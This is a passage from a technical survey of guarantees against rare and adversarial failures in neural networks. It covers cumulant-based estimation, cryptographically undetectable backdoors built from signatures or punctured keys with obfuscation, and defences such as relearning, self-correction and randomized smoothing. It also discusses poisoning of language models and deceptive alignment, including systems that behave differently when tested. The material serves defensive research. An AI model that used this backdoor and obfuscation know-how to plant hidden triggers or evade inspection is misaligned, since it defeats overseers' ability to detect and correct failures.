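ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that a mechanistic estimate never relies on unchecked inputs resembling checked ones. Suppose a model takes n-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of zero, and the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n, because the checked inputs add 100 to the total and the known structure suggests an average of zero for the rest. This rule makes sense for a system that may behave differently when tested.

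The explanation is needed because simple assumptions of independence can be wrong for networks. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second calculates the same function again and checks that the answers agree. They always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time and treats the function as a coin flip estimates that they agree half the time.

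ARC treats matching sampling as a minimum standard. It expects a method that matches sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on highly structured models, including trained networks.

### Results for random networks

So far, the strongest results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate summary statistics of each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. These statistics are called cumulants. The first are means and covariances, and the higher ones describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve.

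For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used a more common type.

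The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probabilities fell to almost one in 57 million.

The estimates are differentiable, so a developer could in principle train a network to lower its estimated probability of failure without ever seeing a failure. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training a small network to copy a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

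None of this yet applies to useful models, because training makes the weights far from random. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. In 2026, it opened a public contest to estimate the average activations of random networks. ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard". One entrant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that an improved form of sampling scored 23 times better than the analytic method they had started with. This result shows that sampling is hard to beat even on random networks, though a single entry doesn't refute the principle.

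The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives one researcher's personal view of what else is missing. ARC has not fully understood any non-trivial case in which an estimator uses an explanation of a network's structure. It has spent very little time on realistic input distributions, and it has no mathematical definition of a catastrophe whose probability it could estimate.

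### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Someone who plants a failure can make it much harder to notice. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) built one from digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model misbehaves when its input contains a valid signature, which the key holder can add to any input by changing it slightly.

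Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Someone who can only query the original and altered models cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ. For some kinds of model, even someone with all the parameters cannot feasibly tell the two apart. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. The failure set F then has negligible weight under ordinary inputs, and finding a failure is trivial for the key holder but prohibitively hard for everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it.

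### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger at the moment it arrives. They define this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to a known class:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution P and an original function f.
2. A random draw from P determines the trigger.
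3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from P.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best probability of winning is the larger of one half and 1 − Cdε, where C is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension. Detection is therefore reliable only when ε is far below 1/d.

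The defender wins by relearning the function. They label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function they received, use these examples to predict the correct answer on the suspicious input, and repeat this many times with new examples. If most predictions disagree with the received function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. Each set is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no input on which the altered function differs from f. It is also large enough for accurate predictions, because the error rate is at most d divided by the number of examples. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each set has about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

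Rarer backdoors are thus easier to detect in this game. A class with a small VC dimension has limited flexibility, so a function in it that differs from a normal one at a random trigger but almost nowhere else has to be unusual. But large neural networks typically have a VC dimension at least about as large as their number of parameters, so for a network with a billion parameters, the theorem helps only if ε is far below one in a billion.

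### Why the trigger has to be random

The theorem fails if the attacker knows the trigger before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions that has a VC dimension of only one. Each function outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. The attacker chooses the original function whose special input is the trigger, then an altered function with a different special input, chosen at random. Whether the defender is given the original or the altered function, it sees a function with a random special input and another random input on which the function outputs 0. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender can only guess which function it has.

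The guarantee is therefore also an average, taken over triggers, but real attackers can often choose their own. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, and they acknowledge that nothing makes the trigger random there either. They add that relearning is an unsatisfying defence against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process is supposed to have caused the problem.

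### Obfuscated weights

The relearning defence can take exponential time, but an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues show that defence can be even faster than learning for decision trees, which answer by following a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint. A uniformly random input reaches a given endpoint 30 questions deep with probability 2^(−30), so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one input in a million gets that deep. For a backdoor to be rare, its trigger must reach a deep endpoint in either the original tree or the altered one. A randomly chosen trigger seldom does so in the original, so the defender can reject inputs that end up very deep. This defence depends on how the function reaches its answer, as ARC's estimators are meant to.

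For general programs, no efficient defence works if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Cryptographers have constructed such obfuscators, whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

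In Christiano and colleagues' proof, the original function uses a secret key to produce random-looking bits. The attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same bits everywhere except at the trigger, where it reveals nothing about the right answer. The attacker then stores the wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the program. An efficient defender who has the complete code and the trigger can do hardly better than guessing whether the program was altered. But anyone with the original key can calculate the right answer and immediately see that the program's answer is different.

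ARC wants to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights, because knowing how the weights were produced can change the estimated failure rate. Suppose that a system fails when the SHA-256 fingerprint of a 128-bit input equals a stored value. If someone chose the stored value at random, it almost certainly matches no input, and the best estimate of the failure rate is 2^(−256). If someone calculated it from an input of their choice, the failure rate is about 2^(−128), which is larger by a factor of more than 10^38. The two stored values look alike, but a record of how the value was chosen would show which estimate applies.

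ARC therefore also states its principle in a version where a second algorithm observes training and builds the explanation as the network learns. This algorithm is allowed about as much computation as training. ARC argues that training is an efficient process that puts structure into the weights, so another efficient process should be able to record that structure as it appears. In its 2026 account, ARC says this monitoring is necessary for estimates that withstand an adversary, but no one has demonstrated it on a fully trained network.

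Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, though it could plausibly obscure a network's workings in a looser sense. Watching training might be enough to deal with that, but it would not help someone who downloads weights from a developer they don't trust, because a malicious developer would also control the record of how the model was trained.

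## Can an average guarantee be turned into a worst-case one?

A calculated failure rate is still an average over inputs that someone assumes to be random, and an adversary can choose inputs that aren't. For some problems, the defender can get around this by converting the adversary's input into other inputs that are random whatever the adversary chose, running the system on those, and working out the answer to the original input from the outputs. The average guarantee then applies to every input the adversary could choose.

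Quicksort is a simple case. With a fixed rule for choosing pivots, it is slow on sorted lists. If the program shuffles the list first, or picks each pivot at random, any list of different items takes the same time on average as a randomly ordered one. Unlucky random choices can still make a run slow, but no ordering of the list makes this more likely than another.

This works only if the adversary must choose the list without knowing the coin flips. McIlroy's program defeats random pivots too, because it makes up the items' values during the sort, in response to each pivot the routine picks. A routine that gets its random numbers from a generator with a known seed is as predictable as one with a fixed rule.

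The new guarantee is that, for every input, the probability of failure over the defender's coin flips is at most some small number δ. An adversary who submits the same input k times can still succeed with probability up to kδ, so δ has to be small enough that kδ stays small even when k is large.

### Correcting a program from its own answers

Suppose a program C is meant to compute a linear function f, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and that C is wrong on 1% of inputs. The inputs are lists of whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime. To find f(x), the defender draws a random input r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts:

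C(x + r) − C(r).

If both replies are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). The input r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, whatever x is. Each reply is therefore wrong with probability 1%, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2%. This bound holds even though the two inputs are related, because the probability that at least one of two events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

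For example, suppose C is meant to multiply by 7 modulo 1,009 but fails on ten inputs, including 5. To find 7 × 5, the defender might draw r = 600 at random, run C on 605 and 600, and subtract the second result from the first, which gives 199 − 164 = 35. The defender runs C on 5 only if the random draw happens to require it.

Repeating the procedure with new random inputs and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer. If each trial has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six of 11 trials are wrong is about 3 in 100 million. So 22 runs of a program that fails on 1% of inputs, two per trial, give an answer that is almost certainly right for any input. This holds even if an adversary placed the failures and knows exactly where they are.

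Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this kind of self-correction around 1990. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) explains that the method works whenever the program is right on more than three quarters of inputs, because each trial is then right more than half the time.

A similar method works for polynomials. The defender draws a random direction r and takes points x + tr for different values of t. Each point other than x is uniformly random. Along this line, a polynomial f of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in t alone, which d + 1 values determine. The defender runs the program at d + 1 points other than x and uses the results to calculate the value at t = 0, which is f(x). If d is 3 and the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, each trial fails with probability at most 4%.

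### Which problems allow this

Computer scientists call such a method a random self-reduction, because it reduces any instance of a problem to random instances of the same problem. In *Optimal Random Self-Reductions for All Linear Problems*, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026) extended it to programs that are usually wrong. Their result covers every problem that consists of multiplying an input by a fixed matrix over a finite field, such as computing a discrete Fourier transform or encoding a message in a linear error-correcting code.

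Suppose the program O is right on only 1% of inputs. The defender draws a random z and computes O(x + z) − Mz, using a stored value of Mz. The result is right about 1% of the time, so a few hundred attempts will very probably include a right answer. To recognise it, the defender takes a random vector s and checks whether each candidate y satisfies s·y = (sM)·x, using a stored value of sM. A wrong candidate passes with probability at most one half, so a few such checks usually rule it out. With suitable stored values, this gives a circuit that is right on 90% of inputs. The subtraction method then makes it right with probability at least 80% on every input, and repeating it raises that probability further.

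The drawback is that someone must first supply correct stored values, which complexity theorists call advice. Hirahara and Shimizu prove that, over small fields, any classical method that takes much less time than reading the whole matrix needs advice. For example, if a matrix has only a few non-zero entries, a program that always answers zero is right on a noticeable share of inputs. Correcting it requires finding those entries, and a method that reads only a small part of the matrix will mostly miss them. A quantum method from 2024 needs no advice.

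Other recent results concern nonlinear problems. Hirahara and Shimizu also studied multiplying two matrices over a field with p elements, where p is prime. Random guessing would get 1/p of the entries right. They showed that an efficient algorithm that does slightly better than this on random matrices can be turned into one that is right on all matrices with high probability.

In *Hardness Amplification Beyond Boolean Functions*, Shimizu and Yasunaga study the problem of counting triangles in a graph. They show that if a circuit counts them correctly in a fixed fraction of random graphs, however small, then a somewhat larger randomized circuit counts them correctly in every graph with probability at least two thirds. Earlier reductions required the original circuit to be right almost always. The proof shows that the larger circuit exists but gives no efficient way to construct it.

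Self-correction thus needs a way to turn a chosen input into inputs that each look like a draw from the reference distribution P, and a rule for recovering the answer to the chosen input from the replies to the others. Most learned tasks have neither. Adding a random photograph to a photograph of a stop sign gives a double exposure, which is not a typical photograph, and its label is little help in identifying the sign. No known formula connects the right answer to a medical question with the right answers to random medical questions.

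Self-correction also can't turn a guarantee weighted by simplicity into a worst-case one. It works because adding x to a uniformly random r gives another uniformly random value. If r comes from the universal distribution m instead, x + r is not distributed like r, and its density ratio to m can be about 2^(K(x)), up to a constant factor. A guarantee m(F) ≤ ε therefore limits the error only when K(x) is below about log₂(1/ε) bits. But such an x has weight greater than ε under m, so the guarantee already excludes it from F.

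### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model with a backdoor is still right on nearly all inputs, so self-correction should remove backdoors, even the cryptographic ones that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) worked out when it does. They compare it to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

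The defender receives a model from an untrusted company and wants answers that would be essentially the same whether or not the company had planted a backdoor. This requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on fresh random examples. It also requires the true answers to follow, at least approximately, a known, simple kind of rule, for inputs with a known distribution. The defender must assume this second condition, but it concerns only the task. The attacker may build any model that passes the accuracy test and may choose the input.

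Goldwasser and colleagues first consider answers that are close to a linear function of n real numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. Plain subtraction fails because x − r may lie outside the region, where the model's accuracy is unknown. The defender instead draws two points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region. The model is probably accurate at both points, so the defender can use the straight line through the two answers to estimate the answer at x. The defender repeats this and takes the median, which removes the effect of occasional wrong answers.

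Extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one on every input, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. A model that predicts house prices from 100 features would have to be accurate to within $5 for most houses to guarantee every price to within $10,000. An attacker can still fully control where the answer falls within that $10,000 margin, although an improved method prevents systematic bias if the noise in the true prices is harmless.

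For polynomials of degree d in n features, the errors grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million for degree 3 and 100 features, ignoring constants. But the method needs no labelled examples beyond those used to test the model, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. Learning such a polynomial from scratch would take a number of examples that grows at least as fast as a power of n.

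Another construction produces a whole clean model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether a particular group of bits contains an odd number of ones. If every parity in the true rule has a weight of magnitude at least τ, then any model that is accurate enough on average must give noticeable weight to exactly the same parities. The defender finds these parities by querying the model, discards the model, and estimates the weights again from fresh honest examples. The attacker has no influence on the result, because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities.

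This covers shallow decision trees, but the required accuracy is high. For trees of depth at most seven on 128-bit inputs, τ is 1/64, and the theorem requires an error rate of at most about 1.7 in a million.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that if a task has no structure, so that the answer to one question gives no information about any other, querying the suspect model is hardly more useful than collecting random labelled examples. Removing a backdoor then takes about as much work as training a new model. Real tasks lie between these extremes, but nobody has shown that tasks such as writing software or answering medical questions have the required structure.

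In their setting, the attacker chooses the trigger but not the distribution, which nature determines. This reverses the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, in which the attacker chose the distribution and the trigger had to be random.

Limiting the attacker's access to training also helps. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add training examples whose labels depend on a secret rule. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise the rule, then a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that no efficient defender could learn.

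In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two rules with secret keys. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of working triggers, which may be hard to get, and learning the rule does not by itself remove the backdoor. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness of training, so it excludes the undetectable backdoors of 2022, which require such access.

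### Randomized smoothing

Photographs have no algebraic structure to exploit, but a little noise usually doesn't change their labels. Randomized smoothing uses this fact to protect image classifiers. It adds random Gaussian noise to copies of a picture and takes a vote over the classifier's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much an attacker can alter the picture without changing the result.

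Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns the same label for every picture within distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function used earlier. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, R is about 1.16. If only 90% do, R is 0.64.

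To prove the two-class case, suppose that the ordinary classifier gives the other label to 1% of the noisy copies. When an attacker moves the picture, the noisy copies move with it. The 1% grows fastest if the copies with the other label fill a half-space and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length σ, the share is then Φ(−2.33 + 1), or about 9%. It reaches one half only after a move of 2.33σ, so no shorter move can change the vote.

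Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a distance within which the label cannot change. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network and covers every alteration within that distance, whether or not it has a short description.

The defender can only estimate p_A by sampling, which limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can state with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.9993, so the certified radius is at most 3.2σ. With a million copies, the limit rises only to about 4.35σ.

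These radii are small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculate that an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same budget spread over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image could change each value by only about two thirds of a step.

### What smoothing costs

More noise permits a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. Without smoothing, a large image classifier called BEiT labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 74.4% for a smoothed BEiT classifier with σ at 0.5, and 56.0% with σ at 1.0. For both smoothed results, a separate diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, first removed much of the noise from each copy.

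Better training has recovered some of the loss. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the diffusion model makes mistakes when it removes noise, and trained the classifier on the mistakes that confused it most. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the one shown. Accuracy without attack is in brackets.

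| Certified radius | Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The newer figures come from only 100 test photographs, so each could be off by nearly ten percentage points. Still, the improvement since 2019 is too large to be sampling error.

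Sun and colleagues instead let the amount of noise vary between pictures. One smoothed network chooses the noise level, and another classifies the picture with that level. The certificate holds as long as the chosen level stays constant near the picture, which the first network's smoothing guarantees with high probability. On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method with variable noise. At a radius of 2.0, it certified fewer than the earlier method, 17.0% compared with 25.2%.

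A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same near a photograph, but not that the label is correct. An attacker can also choose which photograph to start from, as with the adversarial PAC-Bayes bounds, and at a radius of 1.0 more than a third of the photographs have no certificate for a correct label.

Smoothing does not remove backdoors either, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen picture, so that nearly all noisy copies of the picture get the same wrong label. Ordinary pictures fall in that neighbourhood so rarely that the model's average accuracy hardly changes. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries the model at points spread over the whole distribution.

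### Smoothed analysis

Theorists use a similar idea to explain why some algorithms with a terrible worst case work well in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under linear constraints. The method moves from corner to corner of the region of possible plans, and on some contrived problems with n variables, a common version visits all 2^n corners. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem, and then random noise slightly changes its numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that whatever problem the adversary chooses, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average over the noise.

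Smoothed analysis gives a guarantee between an average one and a worst-case one. It covers an adversary who can choose an input approximately but not exactly, because random noise then changes it slightly. In a factory's planning problem, measurement error may provide that noise. An attacker who types in the numbers directly faces no such noise, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The defender could add the noise, as in randomized smoothing, and the guarantee would then apply to every submitted problem. But the algorithm would be solving a slightly different problem from the one submitted. That is acceptable if small changes hardly affect the right answer, but randomly changing one character of a computer program or one digit of an account number can change the right answer completely.

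### Security amplification

Language and general reasoning have neither an algebraic rule to exploit nor a harmless kind of noise. For systems that work in these domains, Christiano proposes security amplification, which aims to increase the amount of search needed to find a failure in repeated steps. The method starts with an agent A, such as a person or a model that imitates one, and uses many copies of it to build a slower system A⁺ that is harder to attack. It then trains a fast model to imitate A⁺ and repeats the process with the new model.

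Each step has to multiply the time an attacker needs to search for a failure. If every step doubles that time, 30 steps increase it about a billion-fold, but if every step adds an hour, 30 steps add little more than a day. Christiano also wanted to remove weaknesses without having to find them, since the attacker may be cleverer than the defender. This is more ambitious than adversarial training, which repairs the failures a search has found.

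A majority vote over several runs helps when an agent occasionally makes random mistakes, but not when an input misleads the agent every time. Christiano therefore suggested a procedure called meta-execution, in which no copy of the agent sees the whole input. Each copy looks at a small piece, answers questions about it, and passes messages to other copies, which decide how to combine the pieces.

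Suppose the agent fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one copy of the agent might see only the word "solitaire", while another works with a message saying that someone is not doing a certain activity, and asks other copies about the activity when necessary. The system could then understand the phrase without any copy reading it. The copies would also vary their wording at random, so an attacker would have to engineer a situation that makes them likely to write the phrase to each other anyway. Christiano expected this to be much harder than typing the phrase.

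The defender's random choices again separate the attacker's input from what the agent sees. In self-correction, a theorem gives the distribution of those choices, but in meta-execution the agent itself writes the messages, and an attacker may be able to influence them in ways nobody has predicted.

Christiano was less sure about arguments that persuade the agent when they shouldn't. Splitting an argument into steps helps if one step is faulty, because other copies can examine that step more closely. But an argument might convince the agent, and its evaluation might also look convincing when the agent reviews it in outline, and so on at every further level of review. Such a fixed point would survive any number of rounds, so more rounds could never make a failure harder to find than that argument. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and was not certain that an argument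 that passes every review should count as a failure.

Critics also objected that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, so an attacker might get it to run a harmful program even if each copy handles only an innocent-looking piece. Dividing up the input could also make such an attack harder for the copies to notice. Even if the approach worked, it would remove only weaknesses inherited from the original agent, and training the fast model to imitate A⁺ can introduce new ones.

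Christiano later added a note to the proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution on its own can't work, so there is still no working method for security amplification.

### Answers that come with proofs

Another approach is to let the system fail but reject its wrong answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train models to prove each answer to a separate program, the verifier. For example, a model might output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be greater than 6.

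A sound verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, even if an attacker built the model. The average guarantee now concerns only how often the model proves a right answer. An attacker can still search for questions the model fails on, but the user then gets no answer instead of a wrong one, much as a pessimistic imitator asks for help when its hypotheses disagree.

Formal verification checks the model in advance instead of checking each answer. A typical verifier tries to prove that a network gives the same label to every picture within a given distance of a photograph. Exact methods always settle the question given enough time. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a robust network. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. In 2025, Sun and colleagues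 still described methods that give certainty without sampling as scaling poorly to large models.

Both approaches need a mathematical specification, and they guarantee nothing beyond it. A verifier for greatest common divisors needs only the definition of a divisor. For an image classifier, one can state exactly that small changes to a picture don't change its label, but no formula defines which pictures show a stop sign. For medical advice, a developer would have to write down what makes an answer harmful or use a second model as the judge. With a second model, the guarantee again covers only what that model flags.
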